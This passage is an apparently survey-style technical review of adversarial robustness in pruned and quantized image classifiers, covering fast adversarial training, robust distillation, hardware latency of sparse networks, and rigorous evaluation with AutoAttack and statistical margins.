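*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revisits the one-step attack that had failed in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but starts it from a random point inside the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the attack takes a step of 10/255 and then projects the result back into the budget. In units of 1/255, a pixel with a positive gradient that starts at an offset of −5 ends at +5, while one that starts at +3 would reach +13 and is clipped to +8. The changes to pixels therefore vary in size as well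 as direction, whereas the plain one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by exactly 8.

An epoch takes 2 units, so three epochs take 6 instead of 63. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes, while earlier work with free training took ten hours. Some of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once, rather than from the attack, and both of these also speed up multi-step training.

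During single-step training, accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even jumps. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting, by contrast, sets in gradually, also affects multi-step training, and leaves the network fairly robust.

This happens because the network can lower its single-step training loss without becoming robust. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1 at the original, 3.0 after a change of 4/255 in the attack's direction, and 0.1 again at 8/255. A single step of 8/255 skips the peak and lands where the network is right, so the training loss is low. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the peak and fools the network. Single-step training doesn't penalize such a peak, and producing one is easier than becoming robust.

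The trainer can detect the collapse by running a ten-step PGD attack on one held-out batch every hundred batches or so and comparing the resulting accuracy with one-step accuracy. This adds about 5% to the compute, since a hundred training batches take 200 passes and the check takes ten. Checking once per epoch is too infrequent when the run lasts three epochs. If PGD accuracy drops sharply while one-step accuracy doesn't, the trainer should go back to the last checkpoint before the drop. It is sensible to continue from there with two or three PGD steps per batch.

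Several methods try to prevent the collapse instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random nearby point $x+\eta$ point in different directions:

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

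If the two gradients agree, the loss is nearly linear inside the budget, and one step works about as well as many. The penalty contains a gradient, so minimizing it requires differentiating twice, which uses up much of the time saved by taking one step. *Make Some Noise* (2022) gets similar robustness about three times faster by starting from a larger random perturbation and not clipping the result to the budget. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) checks linearity without a second derivative. It picks two random points in the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalizes the difference between the third point's loss and the value interpolated from the other two losses.

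Recent work on compressed networks uses single-step training when the dataset is so large that PGD would take too much compute. *S2AP* (Piras et al., October 2025) used ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but switched to Wong and colleagues' fast method for 25 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning there took about 50 units of compute instead of 275. A ResNet50 with 80% of its weights pruned by HARP scored 33.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 36.8% for the dense network, so its robustness didn't collapse. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/255, but scores this high for a ResNet50 look more like results at the usual 4/255. *ARMOR* (March 2026) still trains with ten PGD steps, but on much smaller datasets.

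That division seems reasonable for fine-tuning in general. On CIFAR-10, three epochs with PGD take minutes, so there is little to gain from a faster method that can fail without warning. Quantized networks need extra care because a single-step attack relies on one gradient, which the straight-through estimator only approximates.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation replaces or supplements the labels with the predictions of a robust teacher. For a compressed network the natural teacher is its own dense version. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2020) proposed *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, or ARD, which trains a student $S$ to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher $T$ gives on the clean one:

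$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,S^{\tau}(x+\delta)\big) \ +\ (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S(x), y\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The temperature $\tau$ divides the class scores before they become probabilities. For three classes with scores 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2% at $\tau=1$, and 54%, 26% and 20% at $\tau=4$. A higher temperature gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

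Goldblum and colleagues found that students trained with ARD were more robust than networks of the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training. RSLAD, from *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), goes further and drops the labels. It uses the teacher's probabilities as the target for both clean and attacked images, and its attack looks for the change that moves the student furthest from the teacher:

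$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) \ +\ \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

The idea is that a robust teacher's probabilities are a better training target than a label, which assigns all the probability to one class even when the image could plausibly belong to two.

Neither method reduces the compute per epoch. The attack on the student still takes $K$ steps, and the teacher adds a forward pass, which is about a third of a unit if the two networks are the same size. Both methods can improve the result of a given amount of training and be combined with an attack that takes less compute, as Goldblum and colleagues did in an accelerated version of ARD.

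Leaving out the attack would save far more compute. Goldblum and colleagues found that a student trained only on clean images can inherit much of its teacher's robustness, though this depends on the teacher.

### Pruning without attacked images

Jian and colleagues built a pruning method on this effect. PwoA (pruning without adversarial examples) starts from a robust dense model, prunes it, and fine-tunes it on ordinary images only. It is meant for someone who downloads a robust model that another group trained at great expense and wants to run it on a small device. The user doesn't need to know how the original group trained the model.

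Its main loss is the distance between the teacher's and student's softened predictions on clean images. Jian and colleagues left out the label term because they found that it did not improve robustness. They enforce sparsity with ADMM, as in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?*, but use this loss instead of the loss on attacked images.

They also add a penalty on what each layer passes on:

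$$\lambda_x \sum_l \text{HSIC}(X, Z_l) \ -\ \lambda_y \sum_l \text{HSIC}(Y, Z_l)$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $Z_l$ the output of layer $l$. In practice, the program compares every pair of images in a batch, and HSIC is large if pairs with similar inputs also have similar layer outputs. Lowering the first sum makes the layers less sensitive to details of the input, including an attacker's changes, while raising the second sum keeps the information that identifies the class.

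Without such measures, pruning on clean images badly damages robustness. When Jian and colleagues pruned half the weights of a robust wide residual network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, the network lost all its robustness to AutoAttack.

In their survey, Piras and colleagues retested PwoA on CIFAR-10, using the robust dense models from their HARP experiments as teachers. The figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255, with clean accuracy first where there are two:

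| Sparsity | ResNet-18, PwoA | ResNet-18, HARP (robust only) | VGG16, PwoA | VGG16, HARP (robust only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense teacher | 81.30% / 49.48% | 49.48% | 80.18% / 45.09% | 45.09% |
| 90% | 83.29% / 45.35% | 45.40% | 67.50% / 30.49% | 42.83% |
| 95% | 82.58% / 41.25% | 45.69% | 65.85% / 26.39% | 41.21% |
| 99% | 76.33% / 28.95% | 45.50% | 58.36% / 15.43% | 42.02% |

On ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, PwoA matches HARP without using any adversarial images and keeps 92% of the teacher's robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity it keeps only 59%, and even magnitude pruning with LAMP does better, with a robust accuracy of 36.98%. PwoA does poorly throughout on VGG16, where its loss of clean accuracy suggests a problem more basic than lost robustness.

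Filter pruning follows a similar pattern. With half of ResNet-18's filters removed, PwoA has 44.79% robust accuracy, slightly above HARP's 42.73%. With 90% removed, PwoA has 28.56% and HARP has 41.59%.

A likely explanation is that matching the teacher on clean images does not directly constrain the student's outputs on nearby images. A lightly pruned student starts with most of the teacher's important weights, so if the two networks agree on the clean images, they probably agree on nearby ones too. A student with 1% of the weights must produce the same answers in a different way, and many ways of doing so leave it open to attack.

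Jian and colleagues report that PwoA trains four to seven times faster than adversarial pruning methods of similar robustness. Estimates from the accounting rule are consistent with this. PwoA's 150 epochs take about one and a third units each, including the teacher's forward pass, for a total of 200 units before the HSIC penalty. HYDRA's 120 epochs of pruning and fine-tuning take 1,320 units at ten attack steps.

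However, three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning take 63 units with 20 attack steps and 33 with 10. PwoA needs little compute compared with long adversarial pipelines, but not compared with a very short one. Comparing PwoA with three adversarial epochs on the same pruned network, starting from the same robust model, would be more useful than another comparison with HYDRA.

### When the savings repay the training

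Training uses compute once, while the compressed network saves a little on every image it classifies. A forward pass takes about a third of the compute in a training step, so one unit on CIFAR-10 equals roughly 150,000 classifications by the dense network.

Three epochs of fine-tuning at 63 units therefore take as much compute as about 9.5 million classifications. If compression halves the compute per classification, the network must classify 19 million images to save as much compute as the fine-tuning used. A camera that classifies 30 images a second reaches that number in about a week.

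*S2AP*'s pruning and fine-tuning stages use 1,320 units of compute, equivalent to 198 million classifications, not counting the pretraining of the dense model. If compression reduces computation fourfold, the compressed model saves that much after 264 million images, which takes one camera 102 days or a thousand cameras about two and a half hours. Training compute therefore matters less than robustness and inference speed for models that run at scale. It matters more for a researcher comparing many settings or a company that retrains its models every week.

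A fourfold reduction in arithmetic operations is realistic for ResNet18. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues also removed whole channels (a filter together with its output). With four times fewer operations, the network pruned with HARP kept 49.60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, about the same as the dense network's 49.36%. With 15 times fewer, it kept 48.28%, but the one pruned with HYDRA fell to 38.69% and a VGG16 pruned with HARP fell to 37.38%, so the larger reduction is much less dependable.

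These break-even figures assume that fewer operations mean proportionally less time and energy. Often they don't.

### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

Processors and graphics cards multiply matrices quickly because they load long runs of neighboring numbers and multiply many of them at once. A zero in such a run takes as long to multiply as any other number. To skip it, the program has to store the positions of the nonzero weights, look up each position, and fetch the matching input from a different place in memory. Some rows also have more nonzero weights than others, so parts of the chip sit idle while the rest finish.

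If this irregular routine does each useful multiplication at a fraction $r$ of the normal speed, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{r}{1-\text{sparsity}}$$

With $r=0.1$, a network at 90% sparsity runs as fast as the dense one. At 50% sparsity it takes five times as long as the dense network, and at 99% it takes a tenth as long. The value of $r$ depends on the chip, the layer and the program, so sparsity alone is a poor guide to speed. Piras and colleagues note in their survey that getting the full benefit requires dedicated hardware.

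Storing the positions of the remaining weights also takes memory. A ResNet-18 with 11 million 32-bit weights occupies 44 megabytes. At 90% sparsity, with 16 bits to record each position, it occupies 6.6 megabytes, so it is 6.7 times smaller rather than ten. With 8-bit weights, the positions take twice as much space as the weights. The pruned network then occupies 3.3 megabytes, only 3.3 times less than the 11 megabytes of the dense 8-bit version.

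Some recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros when two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which keeps the pattern regular but limits the useful sparsity to 50%.

### From pruned filters to a faster chip

*ARMOR* focuses more directly on inference speed than the other studies. It prunes networks that recognize vehicles and ships in radar images, for use on devices such as small satellites. The networks are meant to run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to fit a particular network.

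Starting from an adversarially trained network, the method removes one channel at a time. For each remaining channel it calculates

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{predicted hardware saving}}{\text{importance} + \text{a small constant}}$$

and removes the channel with the highest value. The saving can be in operations, latency (the time to classify one image) or chip resources. It comes from formulas that describe the planned circuit, so nobody has to build the circuit to find out. The best measure of importance estimated how much the loss would change without the channel.

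After each pruning step, a 20-step PGD attack on a small set of images measures robustness. Pruning stops once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. The network then gets ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, using a ten-step attack, before quantization. Because pruning stops so early, the fine-tuning has little robustness to restore.

The checks may well take more compute than the fine-tuning. If the search removes 500 channels and tests 200 images each time, it makes two million passes. The vehicle dataset, MSTAR, has 2,747 training images, so those passes amount to about 730 units, compared with 110 for the fine-tuning.

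These are the results on MSTAR, under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. Attn-CNN and Two-Stream are small networks designed for radar images. Each cell with accuracies gives clean and then robust accuracy:

| Network | Dense | Pruned, fine-tuned, INT8 | Size | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57% / 75.71% | 97.48% / 73.77% | 1.96 to 0.54 MB | 585 to 123 million |
| AlexNet | 92.29% / 75.42% | 92.41% / 73.11% | 228 to 12.5 MB | 236 to 77 million |
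| Two-Stream | 94.76% / 83.79% | 94.06% / 82.47% | 1.01 to 0.18 MB | 236 to 62 million |

Robust accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The test attack differs from the training attack only in its number of steps, and there are no AutoAttack results, so true robust accuracy is probably lower than reported.

The latencies, in milliseconds per image, show how much the hardware matters. All of these networks use 8-bit weights:

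| Network | Graphics card, unpruned | Graphics card, pruned | FPGA, unpruned | FPGA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 0.525 | 0.492 | 1.080 | 0.438 |
| AlexNet | 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.984 | 0.219 |
| Two-Stream | 0.379 | 0.374 | 0.426 | 0.290 |

Pruning made the networks 1.5 to 4.5 times faster on the FPGA but at most 7% faster on the graphics card, even though it removed whole channels. *ARMOR* attributes the small gain on the graphics card to graphics libraries that handle irregular channel counts inefficiently. The networks are also small and process one image at a time, so much of the card may be idle. Rounding to 8 bits helped far more on the graphics card, cutting AlexNet's latency from 1.078 to 0.405 milliseconds.

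The number of operations removed predicts speedup poorly, even on the FPGA. Pruning removed a larger share of operations from Two-Stream than from AlexNet but sped it up much less. This supports using predicted latency to choose which channels to prune. In a comparison without fine-tuning, networks pruned this way were almost always more robust at a given latency than networks pruned by importance alone, especially after heavy pruning.

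The headline speed-up of 68.1 times compares the compressed AlexNet on the FPGA with the uncompressed, 32-bit AlexNet on an ordinary processor, for the ship dataset. When all three devices run the same compressed network, the FPGA is 8.5 times faster than the processor and 2.4 times faster than the graphics card. Attn-CNN is slightly slower on the FPGA than on the graphics card for the ship dataset. The energy savings are more consistent. On MSTAR, the compressed AlexNet used 6 millijoules per image on the FPGA, compared with 32 on the graphics card and 79 on the processor.

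An earlier FPGA design, SMART, ran Attn-CNN in 0.14 milliseconds. At the same clock speed, *ARMOR*'s design took 0.32 milliseconds and used three times the energy. *ARMOR* calls the difference in latency marginal, which understates it, but its design also fits much smaller chips. On a chip with resources similar to those of one made for use in space, pruning for latency cut Attn-CNN's time from 17.38 to 3.33 milliseconds and its robust accuracy from 75.71% to 70.76%.

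## Testing whether the recovered robustness is real

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning can widen the gap between the two by training the network to resist one particular attack, so a high score under that same attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### How earlier defenses failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that the defense itself causes. The paper describes three causes and an attack technique for each:

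| Cause | Example | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the network has no useful derivative | Rounding | Runs the real network forward, but uses a smooth approximation of that part to compute the gradient |
| The network behaves randomly | Noise added to each input | Averages the gradient over many runs |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A loop that feeds its output back in many times | Rewrites the search so that the gradient bypasses the loop |

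The straight-through estimator for quantized networks is a simple case of the first technique.

Carlini and colleagues followed in 2019 with a checklist for testing defenses. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the advice includes using adaptive attacks (ones designed for the particular defense), trying several kinds of attack, and checking that each has converged.

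Advice on how to test defenses did not by itself make the tests reliable. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. One of these defenses, EMPIR, combined networks with different numerical precisions. To attack it, the researchers used an approximate gradient for the rounding step and a loss that weighted the member networks.

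### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed unreliable robustness tests partly to attacks that must be retuned for each defense. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

AutoAttack starts with APGD (Auto-PGD) on the cross-entropy loss. Plain PGD uses the same step size throughout, and its results depend heavily on that choice. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points, for example after steps 22, 41 and 57 of a 100-step run. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if progress has stalled completely, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

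Cross-entropy gives no usable gradient when the class scores are very large, as in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks. AutoAttack therefore also runs APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the class scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the others 9 and 2, the loss is −3/10 = −0.3. Multiplying every score by 40 gives −120/400, which is still −0.3, so large scores don't make the loss's gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a version of DLR that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn.

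The new DLR loss lowers measured robust accuracy more than the adaptive step size does. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.5% under APGD with DLR.

Of the other two attacks, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that fools the network by repeatedly treating the nearby decision boundary as flat and moving toward it. Square, the gradient-free attack that Costa and Pinto also used, makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

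Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. The five CIFAR-10 networks below show why it needs more than one attack. Atzmon and colleagues' network produces very large class scores. Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as activations switch on and off. Chan and colleagues trained theirs to have gradients that look like natural images. The budget is 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031:

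| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% | 58% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
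| Chan and colleagues | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |

APGD with cross-entropy overstates the robustness of Atzmon and colleagues' network by 39 points. FAB fails completely on Xiao and colleagues' network, and Square does very badly on Chan and colleagues'. APGD with DLR is the most dependable of the four attacks, staying within 12 points of the best single attack on all 49 networks.

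Ordinary adversarial training did fairly well on this test, losing three to five points in the top two rows. The methods that take less compute also did fairly well. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training fell from 46.2% to 41.5%, and Wong and colleagues' single-step training fell from 46.1% to 43.2%.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and stronger results exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists the best known accuracy for each network next to AutoAttack's figure.

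One criticism is that much of the computation is wasted. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They compared a robust PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) with a sparse ResNet18 that obfuscates its gradients. A pass here is one forward or backward run through the network:

| Attacks so far | PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy | Passes per image | Sparse ResNet18, robust accuracy | Passes per image |
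|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 61.2% | 186 | 35.7% | 142 |
| + APGD, DLR | 58.6% | 1,260 | 24.4% | 629 |
| + FAB | 58.6% | 2,859 | 24.4% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 58.6% | 5,792 | 13.5% | 1,818 |

FAB found no extra failures in either network. Square found none in the first but lowered the second's robust accuracy by another 11 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used only a quarter of the test images, which gave accuracies about half a point above RobustBench's. Leaving out Square is much riskier for a compressed network, because rounding can hide the gradients that the other three attacks need.

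Running the full set of attacks takes roughly nine times as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. At 5,792 passes per image, testing 10,000 images takes about 58 million passes, while three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with 20 attack steps take about 6.3 million. It therefore makes sense to compare candidates using the two APGD attacks and save the full set for the finished network.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticize AutoAttack because it tests only one budget, doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and doesn't let users control how much computation it uses. They built alternative sets of attacks, each with a fixed number of passes. At 12,000 passes per image, their attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did when the budget limited the straight-line length of the change. This was measured on 13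 networks that weren't used to design the attacks. For the per-pixel budgets common in compression research, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. All of the alternative attacks need gradients, so they can't replace Square on a network that masks its gradients.

### A test protocol

These steps go from the most basic check to the most laborious.

1. **Attack the finished network.** The attack should target the compressed, fine-tuned network in the form that will run on the device, or the closest simulation that provides gradients. Images made on the dense parent test only whether an attack transfers, as in the experiments of Vora and colleagues.

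2. **Use a stronger attack than the one in training.** AutoAttack at the training budget is the usual choice. The software matters too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of any attack in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Testing a public network with a known AutoAttack score first is an easy way to catch a faulty installation.

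3. **Add steps and restarts until the result stops falling.** Each restart begins from a new random point, and an image counts as broken if any run fools the network. Accuracy can then only fall as the attack gets more attempts. It also helps to vary the step size, since Croce and Hein found that plain PGD often levels off after a few steps, however many more it takes.

4. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Every network that predicts more than one class must then have zero robust accuracy. If some images still survive, the attack is failing.

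5. **Compare with attacks that don't use the network's gradients.** These include Square and images made on the dense parent or on a separately trained network. A direct gradient attack should do at least as well as any of them. On Xiao and colleagues' network it did not, because Square beat all three gradient attacks.

6. **Write an adaptive attack if any part blocks gradients.** Ordinary pruning doesn't require this, because multiplying by a fixed mask leaves the network differentiable. Rounded activations, random noise, and rules that keep only the strongest activations all do.

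The third step can change the result a lot. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into features for a classifier), using five restarts for each of two step sizes. After 10 PGD steps, one vision transformer still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, but after 200 steps this fell to 8.4%. Another lost only two points. Seventeen of the 42 lost at least 20 points, and accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which ones would. These networks were not compressed, and most had standard training, so a network fine-tuned on attacked images should lose less accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. The perturbations were also much smaller than usual.

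The longer attacks took 41 GPU-hours instead of 2, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to choose which networks to test further. They use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus that of its closest rival on the clean image, and define drift as

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{margin lost to 10-step PGD} - \text{margin lost to one step}}{\text{margin loss that the gradient predicts}}$$

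If the gradient predicts a loss of 2.0, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 2.5, the drift is 0.5. High drift means the attack gains a lot by changing direction, so further steps may gain more. The 11 encoders with the highest median drift were all among the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by accuracy under the short attack found only 5 of the 17. Someone comparing dozens of masks or bit widths could use drift to choose which to test further, although nobody appears to have tried this on compressed networks.

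Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat longer ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unlimited perturbations don't bring accuracy to zero, random search finds failures that the attack misses, and larger perturbations don't make attacks more successful. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that some networks obfuscate their gradients without showing these signs, so passing all five checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of $\beta$. Many of the pruning experiments use this standard training method, so they need checking too.

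### An audit of pruning papers

In their survey, Piras and colleagues also checked how developers had tested 26 adversarial pruning methods. They count nine methods tested with AutoAttack, though their table marks ten, perhaps because two of those come from the same paper. For the other methods, PGD was the main attack, and three set-ups used fewer than ten steps. Only a few of the 26 methods are older than AutoAttack. Developers who did use AutoAttack often ran it on a few selected networks and relied on PGD for the rest.

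To estimate the effect, Piras and colleagues compared published PGD results with their own AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. The published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher, with an average difference of about 3.9 points over 17 comparisons. These are some of the results for ResNet-18. RobustBird looks for its mask early in adversarial training:

| Method | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Retest, AutoAttack | Difference |
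|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| TwinRep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| RobustBird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| TwinRep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| RobustBird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |

The stronger attack may not explain the whole difference, because Piras and colleagues pruned and trained the networks again. For ADMM, they also had to compare published results at 93.75% sparsity with their own at 90%, which probably understates the gap. But Croce and Hein retested existing networks without retraining them, and the adversarially trained ones also lost about three to five points. A stronger attack is therefore enough to explain most of what the audit found.

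The size of the error varies between methods, so subtracting four points from every PGD result would not correct it. At 95% sparsity, RobustBird leads TwinRep by 0.4 points in the published figures and by 3.1 in the retest. At 90%, TwinRep is slightly ahead in the published figures and slightly behind in the retest. Papers on new pruning methods often report an advantage of only one or two points, which is too small to trust if the evidence comes from PGD alone.

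### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. Drawing one with PGD or AutoAttack requires a separate run at every budget. A minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, gives the whole curve in one run. One approach shrinks the allowed change after each success and expands it after each failure, so the search closes in on the decision boundary.

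Suppose such an attack finds these smallest changes for five images, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the network gets the unmodified image wrong:

| Network | Smallest changes | Accuracy at 0 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 0, 3, 9, 11, 14 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Network A looks better at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but network B looks better at 8/255. Testing at only one budget would not show that their curves cross.

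HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA change rank as the budget grows because their curves cross in this way. Piras and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack called FMN, chose its settings separately for each network on 2,048 images, and drew the curves from the remaining test images. HARP leads at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones, probably partly because of clean accuracy, which is where each curve starts. HARP has the highest clean accuracy of the three and HYDRA the lowest, so HYDRA's curve must fall more slowly for it to lead at large budgets.

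FlyingBird leads only at budgets near 8/255, so its high place in the benchmark depends partly on the choice of budget. HARP does better against much smaller perturbations. Scionis and colleagues found many changes in rank among dense networks too. When they limited the straight-line length of the perturbation, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Under per-pixel limits, however, they saw only one pair change order above the standard budget. A change in order also matters little if the two networks have nearly the same accuracy at each budget.

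Curves can also save computation. Running an attack for more passes can only find smaller successful changes, so it can only lower the curve. If a quick attack puts a new network's curve below the fully tested curve of an existing one, the new network is less robust at every budget, and further testing can't reverse that.

### How large a difference has to be

Test accuracy comes from a sample of images, so it has a sampling error. If $p$ is the robust accuracy and $n$ the number of images, the 95% margin of error is

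$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 45% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±1.0 point on CIFAR-10's full 10,000 test images and ±3.1 points on 1,000. Attacking 1,000 images is enough to detect that a defense has collapsed, but not to confirm that one mask beats another by a point.

The calculation changes when two networks face the same images. Suppose network A has 46% robust accuracy and B has 45% on 10,000 images. If the images were different for each network, the margin on the difference would be 1.4 points, and A's lead could easily be chance. On the same images, only those where exactly one network resists the attack carry information about the difference. Let $b$ be the number where only A resists and $c$ the number where only B does. The margin is then

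$$\frac{1.96}{n}\,\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

If the two networks disagree on 1,000 images, with $b = 550$ and $c = 450$, the margin is 0.6 points, so A's one-point lead is statistically significant. If they disagree on 4,000, with $b = 2{,}050$ and $c = 1{,}950$, the margin is 1.2 points and the same lead is not significant. A paired comparison therefore has a smaller margin when the networks tend to resist attacks on the same images, as a dense network and its lightly pruned version probably do. Papers rarely report $b$ and $c$, but anyone who saves the result for each image can calculate them.

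Neither margin covers differences between training runs. Repeating the whole procedure with a new random seed changes the result even on the same test images. The standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs was below 0.2 points for HARP in two of the papers on pruning masks and about 0.6 points in Thorsteinsson and colleagues' experiments. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, five runs of a small MNIST network gave standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5 points.

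A standard t-test shows how many runs of each method it takes to bring the 95% margin on their average difference below one point:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2 |
| 0.6 points | 5 |
| 1.3 points | 15 |

A one-point gain is convincing only with both several runs and a paired comparison, because more runs don't reduce the error from using a single set of test images. The runs should repeat every random step in the method, including the mask search. Otherwise, they measure only how much the fine-tuning varies.

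### Changes that the usual budget leaves out

A per-pixel budget describes an attacker who changes the whole image very slightly. Other attacks are limited by different norms. The L2 norm limits the straight-line length of the change, the L1 norm limits the sum of all the changes, and the L0 norm limits how many pixels the attacker can change. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel budget of 8/255 permits a total change of about 96, because the attacker can change all 3,072 values. A common L1 budget is 12, which is much smaller in total, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

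The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Scionis and colleagues' per-pixel ranking had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but its accuracy was only 9.1% at an L1 budget of 12. A network trained against L1 attacks had 52.0% accuracy at the same L1 budget and 35.5% at 8/255. Adversarial fine-tuning with per-pixel attacks should therefore not count as protection against sparse attacks. Piras and colleagues' benchmark uses only per-pixel budgets, so it can't show whether pruning makes networks more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

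Patches need a separate test too. Those that Guesmi and colleagues made for quantized networks would exceed every per-pixel budget in common use.

Blur, noise and bad weather can cause mistakes even without an attacker. There is little evidence on how compression affects this kind of robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues describe one study in which Varghese and colleagues pruned and quantized a network for labeling street scenes pixel by pixel. The compressed version handled natural corruptions better than the original. The study didn't test attacks, so it doesn't show whether a network can gain one kind of robustness while losing the other.

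Finally, the input may be unchanged but the hardware may have damaged the network. A common fault on some low-power chips leaves a weight stuck at zero. This has the same effect as pruning a random weight without fine-tuning afterward.

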